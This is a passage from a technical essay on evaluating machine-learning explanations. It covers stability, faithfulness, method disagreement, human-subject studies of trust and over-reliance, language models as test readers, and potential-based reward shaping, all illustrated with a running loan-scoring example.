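Some methods, including LIME and most software for Shapley values, give different answers for the same input because they sample at random. For the original refused applicant, with a = b = c = 1, the estimated Shapley value of a is the share of sampled orders of entry in which a comes before b. With ten orders, its standard error is 0.16, so one run might give 0.3 and the next 0.6. With a thousand, the standard error falls to 0.016.

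Even without randomness, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the explanation. Suppose the lender's notice names only the default with the larger Shapley value. The values hardly differ between the two applicants in the table, but the notice switches from the first bureau to the second. LIME explanations can switch in the same way when the user limits them to a few features. Reporting near-ties would help with this problem, which more sampling would not fix.

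In other cases the model itself changes sharply. The plain gradient involves no sampling or cut-off, so when it jumps, the model's response to small changes has jumped too. This must also be true of the bull mastiff, so its map is weak evidence against the method. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change between neighbouring inputs. The limit gets looser as the model's gradients get larger.

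To separate these causes, a user can first rerun the method on the same input. If the explanation stays the same, the user can then test the model near both inputs. For the two applicants, lowering each default slightly would show that the score responds to a in one case and to b in the other.

### Is high stability always desirable?

Molnar's chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* calls high stability "always desirable", though its definition of stability makes an exception for slight changes in the input that strongly alter the prediction.

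An explanation method is perfectly stable if it gives every input the same explanation, as when a lender sends every applicant the same letter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input changes by up to a fixed distance, and point out that a "vacuous constant explanation" has the best possible score.

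Molnar's exception covers inputs near a decision boundary. If the only adverse entry in a file is a = 0.91, the lender refuses the loan, and if it is a = 0.89, the lender approves it. An explanation of the decision has to change between the two. But the exception does not cover the two applicants in the table, who have the same score. Slightly reducing the default at the first bureau would lower one applicant's score and leave the other's unchanged.

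In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. They measure stability by dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the input, the network's internal activity, or its output. No method was completely stable on three datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average by the measures based on internal activity and output.

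Dividing by the change in output would give the gradient an even worse score for the two applicants, because the output does not change. Dividing by the change in internal activity works better if that activity reflects which default the model is using. The constant letter still gets a perfect score under both versions because its explanation never changes.

Stability therefore needs to be measured alongside faithfulness, but the two don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can improve both. Suppose SmoothGrad averages the lender's gradient over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first applicant's explanation becomes (0.56, 0.44), and the ratio in the table falls from 50 to 5.6. For cuts of 0.1 to one default at a time, infidelity (the average squared error in predicting the change in score) falls from 0.0032 to 0.0016. For cuts of 0.01, however,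 the plain gradient is exactly right and smoothing introduces an error.

Results on real models are similarly mixed. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths attributions by approximating their median under noise. The smoothing slightly lowered some standard faithfulness scores but raised scores on versions of the tests designed to allow for noise. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the balance between properties as a choice that depends on the task.

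### Does faithfulness require stability?

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, arrange the criteria in a hierarchy. A useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility, and stability is a prerequisite for faithfulness. Their reason for the last claim is that an explanation without adequate stability is unlikely to be faithful to the model's internal state. They do not set out the steps, but the argument seems to need these:

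1. A faithful explanation reflects the model's internal state for a given input.
2. Similar inputs put the model in similar internal states.
3. Similar internal states have similar explanations.
4. So faithful explanations of similar inputs are similar, and an unstable explanation is not faithful.

Step 2 fails when the model changes sharply. Pinto and Paquette concede that a highly overfitted model might have explanations that are faithful but not very stable, and they treat this as an edge case. But the lender's formula is not overfitted, and its gradient is unstable wherever the two defaults are about equally serious. Many neural networks apply max(0, x) at every unit, so they contain many similar switches.

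Step 3 fails when a question has several true answers. Either default alone is enough to refuse the original applicant. A program that searches for an anchor might return a on one run and b on the next, and both would be correct.

The claim holds for repeated runs if the question has only one answer. If two runs assign Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.6 to the same entry against the same reference, at least one value is wrong. Instability between inputs is also evidence of unfaithfulness when the user knows that the model varies smoothly in that region. Pinto and Paquette's "unlikely" fits this weaker claim, but "prerequisite" is too strong. They add that stability may be the only criterion that computational tests can measure effectively without human participants. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to use stability in place of faithfulness, but the constant letter would pass a stability test.

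Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one photograph but not the next. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs to see the influences that persist, and may want explanations more stable than the model. Smoothing away an erratic influence would hide part of the answer from an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused their loan.

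### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Consistency is how similar the explanations are for different models that make similar predictions. It is often low because many models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's film, which shows a crime from four perspectives. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error.

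If the lender's two bureaus have agreed about every applicant so far, the formula

w·a + (1 − w)·b + 0.4c

matches every past score for any w between 0 and 1. A method that gave all these models the same explanation would be consistent and wrong.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the range of reliance on a feature across all good models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) applies this idea to every near-optimal small decision tree for a dataset. On the COMPAS data about rearrest, the number of prior offences was very important for some of these trees. On data about bar coupons, features recording how often people visit bars were the most important for all of them. The second result supports a conclusion about the data because it doesn't depend on which near-optimal tree the researcher chose.

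Good models often differ in practice. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that those with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. A developer who chooses a model type for convenience may therefore also be choosing which features a refusal is attributed to.

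Retraining the same type of model can also change how an explanation ranks features. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets; in its proof, a "stable" ranking is one that survives retraining. In its credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and SHAP can rank each first in about half of 20 training runs that differ only in their random seed. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduces such reversals to below 1%, and features that are interchangeable in the data tie.

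Such a tie summarizes the data reasonably well, but it may misdescribe the lender's model. If that model relies only on income, an applicant is entitled to hear about income, even if 12 of the other 24 models would have used debt. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also measures importance across all good models, and its results likewise concern what the data support. Similarly, reward functions can differ in form but make the same actions optimal.

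### Different methods, one model

Disagreement between explanation methods is a separate problem, because the methods are explaining the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared. They judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

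Krishna and colleagues turned these judgements into six measures of agreement between explanations. Suppose one explanation's top three features are defaults, income and age, and another's are defaults, age and savings. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only defaults has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. The next two measures also require the features' signs to match, and the last two compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user.

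The researchers applied six methods to models for tabular data, text and images:

| Data and model | Result |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 14 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
| News articles, recurrent network | Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
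| Photographs as pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

They then showed 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, five pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

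Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, and the researchers chose pairs that disagreed strongly, so the percentages are rough. But even a careful user would have trouble choosing, because faithfulness measures also disagree.

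Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two explanation methods is informative about the methods only if they compute the same quantity, which a plain gradient and a Shapley value do not. Their protocol starts by checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares how they treat absent features. Choices within a single method also matter, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies their effect on flood detection from radar images.

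*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they handle interactions between features and correlations in the data, and looks for regions of the input where they agree. The lender's model has such regions. Among applicants without a default at the second bureau, the score is a + 0.4c, so removing one feature at a time and calculating Shapley values give the same results.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This changes the model as well as its explanations, and the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

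Counterfactual methods also disagree with one another. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compares more than 92,000 explanations and finds that someone who can choose among several explanations can include or exclude particular features at will. A lender could keep an embarrassing feature out of its letters to applicants this way, even if every letter were true. Fixing the method and its settings before looking at individual cases would limit this.

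### What an explanation should state about its limits

*Increasing Trust in Explanations*, a set of university lecture slides, includes the question "How certain is this explanation?" for local explanations. Sampling error is the easiest part of this uncertainty to report. With a thousand sampled orders, the lender could report the Shapley value of the first default with a 95% interval, as 0.50 ± 0.03. The interval covers only sampling error. A different reference could give a value far outside it, so the lender should state the reference too.

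A separate criterion is whether an explanation conveys the model's confidence in its prediction. Molnar asks whether a predicted 4% risk of cancer is equally certain for two patients with different features. An exact attribution of the 4% to those features doesn't show this, since the training data may include thousands of patients like the first and hardly any like the second.

Novelty concerns inputs far from the training data, where both the model and its explanation may be unreliable. For example, if credit bureaus always agree in the training data, an applicant with a default at only one bureau is novel, even though each bureau's entry is ordinary on its own. A novelty warning that checks each feature separately would miss this applicant. The warning should also cover unrealistic inputs created by the explanation method.

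Coverage is the range of cases to which an explanation applies. The anchor a = 1 covers four of the eight possible files in the original example, but a much smaller share of real applicants if defaults are rare. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns that an account of average behaviour may miss an internal pathway that activates only for unusual prompts. An average score hides such gaps, so developers need to list the kinds of prompts they tested and include some chosen to expose other mechanisms.

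## Comprehensibility and usefulness to people

Comprehensibility is how well the intended audience understands an explanation, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Even a faithful and stable explanation can mean nothing to the person who receives it. A programmer can read the lender's formula, max(a, b) + 0.4c, at a glance, but many applicants would learn more from the sentence "A default at either bureau is enough for a refusal."

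Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that understanding depends on the reader's background knowledge. They borrow a distinction from Kulesza and colleagues between functional understanding, which is enough to use something, and structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and can apply this to other circuits. A refused loan applicant mainly needs a functional understanding of which changes would lead to a loan, but a developer looking for faults in the model also needs structural understanding. A comprehensibility score therefore means little without a description of who read the explanation and what they needed it for.

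### Size and effort

Size is the easiest measure of comprehensibility because it doesn't require anyone to read the explanations. Researchers count the rules in a list, the non-zero weights in a linear model or the levels in a decision tree. Different counts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A tree with ten levels of splits can have 1,024 endpoints, which is too many to take in, but each decision follows a path of at most ten splits.

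Counting rules and conditions also doesn't measure whether people understand the terms in them. Suppose the lender switched to a neural network and explained its refusals with the rule "refuse if unit 17 is above 0.5". This single rule has one condition, so it is smaller than the tree that tests a and then b. But applicants don't know what unit 17 responds to, so they can't tell from the rule what to correct.

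In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of rules by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommended certain foods if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy. Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked whether a given recommendation followed the rules, and judged whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly because many others failed the practice questions.

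The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time participants took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

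An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. Only the effects in the two rows about concepts were statistically significant in both settings. Naming a concept once shortens the rules that use it, which would improve a score based on terms per rule, but it slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and all of them had passed the practice questions, so extra difficulty probably made them take longer. The experiment measures how much work the rules take for people who can already use them, but not how many people can use them.

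Response time can also be misleading. People can finish quickly because they skipped the explanation, or slowly because a longer explanation prompted more careful thought. Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times, but online workers also earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so the ratings may partly reflect pay.

### Contrastive and selective explanations

In a 2019 review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Tim Miller argues that everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't name the alternative. Miller also argues that people explain selectively, choosing one or two causes out of many and tending to prefer unusual ones.

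A refused applicant who asks "Why?" probably means "Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?" As before, comparing the applicant with the nearest approved profile gives only the two defaults as the answer. A loan officer might instead ask why this applicant scored 1.4 when another refused applicant, with the same defaults, scored 1.0. The answer is then short employment. Both answers are short and true, but they give different causes because the questions make different comparisons.

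Selecting causes can conflict with completeness. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). A letter that names only the default at the first bureau is sound but not complete. According to Lage and colleagues, Kulesza's study of a recommendation system found that completeness was important for helping participants understand the system accurately. But Lage and colleagues also cite a study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from clinical software led people to rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this overreliance but lowered trust.

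An explanation can more easily be both short and complete if it states which two cases it is contrasting. It can then omit everything the cases have in common, as long as it keeps everything that accounts for their different outcomes. This works less well for a model with hundreds of features, where dozens of small differences may add up to a refusal. No short list of reasons would then be complete, so the letter explaining the refusal should state how much of the difference its reasons cover.

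Miller's evidence concerns the explanations people give and accept. Researchers have to test separately whether those explanations help anyone understand a trained model.

### Predicting what a model will do

The simplest test is to ask people whether they understand, but a convincing explanation can get a high rating even if it is wrong or empty. Simulatability instead measures how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs, which can be checked against the actual outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

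Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both versions of the test to compare five kinds of explanation. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs.

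The design prevented two ways of scoring well without understanding the model. Students were tested on different examples from those explained, because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME explanations, for instance, included the model's predicted probability. The model was also wrong on half of the test inputs, so students could not do well by giving the true answer instead of the model's.

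The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The last column gives their average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the explanations showed the income model's reasons.

| Explanation | Income | Film reviews | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests | Rating (income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3* | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 5.0 |
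| Similar training example (prototype) | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* | 4.2 |
| Steps to a different output | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 4.6 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 5.1 |

The asterisks mark the two statistically significant results. With 20 comparisons in the table, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. The 95% intervals are also wide, at about nine points either way for the two significant results, so some of the other explanations may have helped too. The experiment is stronger evidence against large, general improvements than for any ranking of the methods.

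Ratings predicted these results poorly. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating for the income model but hardly changed accuracy. On individual questions about that model, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. This gives no reason to use ratings instead of a test, although Hase and Bansal note that it does not prove ratings are useless.

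One of their examples shows that a correct explanation may not help predict a model's output. The model classified a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and included other changes, and the model classified it as negative. The anchor applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it couldn't help predict the new result. Likewise, the anchor a = 1 doesn't cover applicants without a default at the first bureau.

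Simulatability scores also have weaknesses. Students could not look back at the examples during the forward test, and some had trouble remembering what they had learned, so a low score may reflect poor memory rather than a poor explanation. General knowledge may also raise scores, since anyone who expects lenders to refuse people with defaults will predict this lender's decisions well without reading an explanation. A simulation test therefore needs a baseline score from people who have not seen the explanations.

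### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Being able to predict a model's output is useful partly because it might help people notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. For almost every flat, all four versions predicted the same price, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

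In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than even people who saw no weights.

Participants who could better predict the model's output did not use the model better. For ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's estimate. But people with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one, even though they reported slightly more confidence in it.

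The experiment also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected the prediction less than those who didn't, even though the weights could have helped them spot the error. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

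The other two experiments suggest that participants overlooked the unusual flat because they had too much to read. In the third, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The evidence on mistakes comes from only two flats and from people who were not property experts, so it shows only that visible weights can hinder error detection. Warning people that an input is unusual, which an explanation should do anyway, helped them detect errors more than showing the weights did.

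### Do explanations improve decisions?

More recent research has focused on whether adding explanations to AI advice improves people's decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. It reports results as standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

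| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice and explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

A difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have only the advice. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the difference was 0.05. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly from one another. Haag left out experiments in which people predict the model's output, so these figures measure usefulness for a task rather than understanding. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after the task, so the analysis would miss some of what people learn from explanations over time.

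*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, looks more favourable because diagnostic performance improved in 23 of its 34 studies. But that count doesn't show how large the improvements were. At least one of them, a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included explanations. Based on Haag's figures, most of a gain like that probably comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

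Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of explanations separately from that of predictions. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with images from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with predictions, and then to 14.3 with explanations, though the second fall was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

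Individual clinicians varied widely around the average. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Unlike in Hase and Bansal's experiment, those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved. However, the researchers could not predict who would benefit from anything they knew beforehand. The study had only ten participants, so both findings need to be replicated.

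Explanations have clearly helped in some settings. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied people working with Bayesian optimisation, a technique that uses the results so far to suggest what to try next. Explanations improved performance, understanding and trust without adding to mental effort, and the study found no evidence of excessive reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that how well AI support works depends on the task. Explanations can have a small effect on average but a large benefit in a particular task, so a developer would need to test them on the task they are meant for.

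### Trust and reliance on wrong advice

Nicolson and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They measure reliance by how far a person's estimate moves towards the model's. Over-reliance means relying on the model when it is worse than the person. In their experiment, explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

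Most research on trust measures it as an attitude. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, which a questionnaire about trust can't establish.

Even measuring people's accuracy can miss over-reliance. Suppose an AI system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They will answer 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the questions correctly. If seeing an explanation leads them to accept 80% of both, their accuracy rises to 68%, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad and now accept 80% of the wrong answers instead of 70%.

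*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that draws on several types of data, found no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode did not change significantly, going from 40.0% to 37.7%.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on AI predictions without meaningfully improving their decisions. Participants who saw only the predictions already relied more on correct ones than on incorrect ones. Persuasive explanations also made decisions take longer. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that over-reliance increased when people could question an assistant about a model.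 Greater trust and understanding partly accounted for this increase, although the evidence is correlational. People with greater trust accepted good advice more often, but they also gave up their own correct answers more often.

The effect of an explanation can depend on the reader. Cau and Spano (2025) measured people's "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who scored low and increased it among those who scored high. This is surprising, because people who enjoy thinking seem more likely to examine an explanation critically.

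Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had explanations. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

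Explanations can lead people to rely too much on a model, but they don't always, so evaluators need to test for this. They have to include cases where the model is wrong and report the results for those cases separately. A lender could give its staff some applications that the model had misjudged and check whether explanations make staff more likely to overrule it.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

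Most papers on explanation methods do not test the explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had words in their titles or abstracts that suggested human participants, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported a study with people.

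The search would have missed papers that mention an experiment only in the main text, so 0.7% is probably too low. Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times that figure would be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which tested explanations on users. The 128 studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many evaluated an explanation only by asking whether it was "explainable" or by comparing it with an obviously worse one.

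### Language models as test readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for software that could replace the participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do the tasks people would use an explanation for, such as predicting a model's output. It compared their performance with human results, including those of Hase and Bansal, and reported that the algorithms did better with explanations that helped people than with ones that did not.

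Language models can read explanations written in ordinary sentences, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses one to do so in a benchmark released that May. The benchmark covers "agentic" explanation systems, in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and describes the results. The systems explain three policies for Crafter, a game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. One policy seeks diamonds, another hoards items, and the third avoids attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios has a game state and a question, such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

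The benchmark scores an explanation in four steps:

1. A language model reads the game state, the question and the explanation, and picks out claims about how the agent behaves.
2. It writes five tests. Each test consists of a claim, a change to the game state, and the action the agent should take in the changed state if the claim is true.
3. Software makes each change and runs the policy.
4. The faithfulness score is the share of the five predicted actions that match what the policy did.

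The language model writes the predictions but does not grade them, so an explanation can't score well just by sounding right. However, the tests are drawn from the explanation's own claims, so an explanation with one simple, safe claim could score 1.0 while leaving out almost everything about the policy. Kim and colleagues therefore report a separate informativeness score, for which a language model rates how much the explanation would help a user predict the agent's actions in other states. The model is instructed to ignore whether the explanation is correct.

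| Explanation system | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, with claims checked (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The third system's explanations seemed informative, but most of the predictions drawn from them were false. FAX, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, tests the claims in its draft before answering, by changing the game state and running the policy. The benchmark tests explanations the same way, so both favour the same kind of claim. Rewriting the draft without testing it scored only 0.18, which suggests that the testing produced the gain. But Kim and colleagues did not compare FAX with a system that ran the policy equally often without checking particular claims.

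A language model's general knowledge can also distort the scores. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and rearrest, explanations written without access to the model being explained scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70 and guessing would score about 0.5. The writer could assume, for example, that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes. When Kim and colleagues retrained each model without its most important feature, the explanations written without access scored lower, but FAX's score did not fall. Such assumptions are less useful for explaining the Crafter policies because different policies can behave differently in the same state.

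Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people could predict the policies from these explanations. A good score shows that a capable reader can derive true predictions from the text, but not that a person would. A language model given the formula for unit 17 could calculate the unit's value for any applicant and predict every refusal, but the applicant still wouldn't understand the formula. Boredom and forgetting are also part of what makes an explanation hard for people, but language models don't get bored, and they don't forget the beginning of a short text before they reach the end.

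A low score is also inconclusive, because it may reflect the reader's limitations rather than the quality of the explanation. When a smaller language model did the scoring, FAX's faithfulness score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, though FAX still ranked first. Both scorers came from the same model family, so their agreement on first place is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated scorers would be.

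Language models are most useful for rejecting bad explanations before researchers recruit human participants. If several different models derive false predictions from an explanation, it probably needs rewriting. To use language models' scores as estimates of human understanding, researchers would have to give people and language models the same explanations and the same unseen inputs, then check whether the explanations that help one group also help the other. They would also have to repeat this for different audiences, since a language model that matches computer science students may not match loan applicants.

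## What a faithful explanation of a reward function must preserve

A lender acts on each score its model produces, so an explanation that predicts the scores also predicts the decisions. A reward function affects an agent's behaviour less directly, because whether a reward encourages a step depends on what the agent could earn by doing something else. An explanation can therefore give the right reward for every step and still mislead people about the behaviour that training will produce.

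### Changing the numbers but not the ranking

Potential shaping changes a reward function's values without changing how it ranks policies. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a safe way to give a learning agent hints. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

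Here r is the original reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is the potential, a number the designer chooses for each state. The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses an amount equal to that potential when it leaves.

The added terms cancel along any route, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs*. The step from s₀ to s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The step from s₁ to s₂ adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms containing Φ(s₁) disappear. After T steps, the total is

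γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent continues forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of 0. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

This argument doesn't depend on where each action leads, so it holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the best policies. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that does so without further assumptions about the environment.

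### A goal that looks like a punishment

Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 lie in a line. Entering state 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. The agent starts in state 1, where it can wait or move to state 2. From state 2 it can move to state 3 or back to state 1. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and a designer shapes the reward with a potential Φ that is 5 in state 2 and 0 in the other states.

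| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 to 3 (the goal) | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Walking straight to the goal originally earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With shaping it earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9. Going to state 2 and back still earns 0, since 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, so the agent can't gain by collecting the 4.5 repeatedly. The best policy under both functions is to walk to the goal.

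An explanation that matches the shaped reward values would show entering state 2 as good and entering state 3 as bad. Someone checking the function before training might conclude that the agent will stop at state 2, and might try to fix a function that works.

The explanation would be less misleading if it compared alternatives. From state 2, entering the goal earns 1 under the original reward, while stepping back and then walking to the goal earns 0.81. Under the shaped reward, the returns are −4 and −4.19. Entering the goal immediately is better by 0.19 under both rewards, because shaping lowers both returns by Φ(2) = 5.

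The two functions are equivalent only for the discount the designer used. An agent trained on the same shaped rewards with γ = 0.5 would earn 2.5 for finishing, but about 2.67 for walking back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever.

### A small error that reverses the ranking

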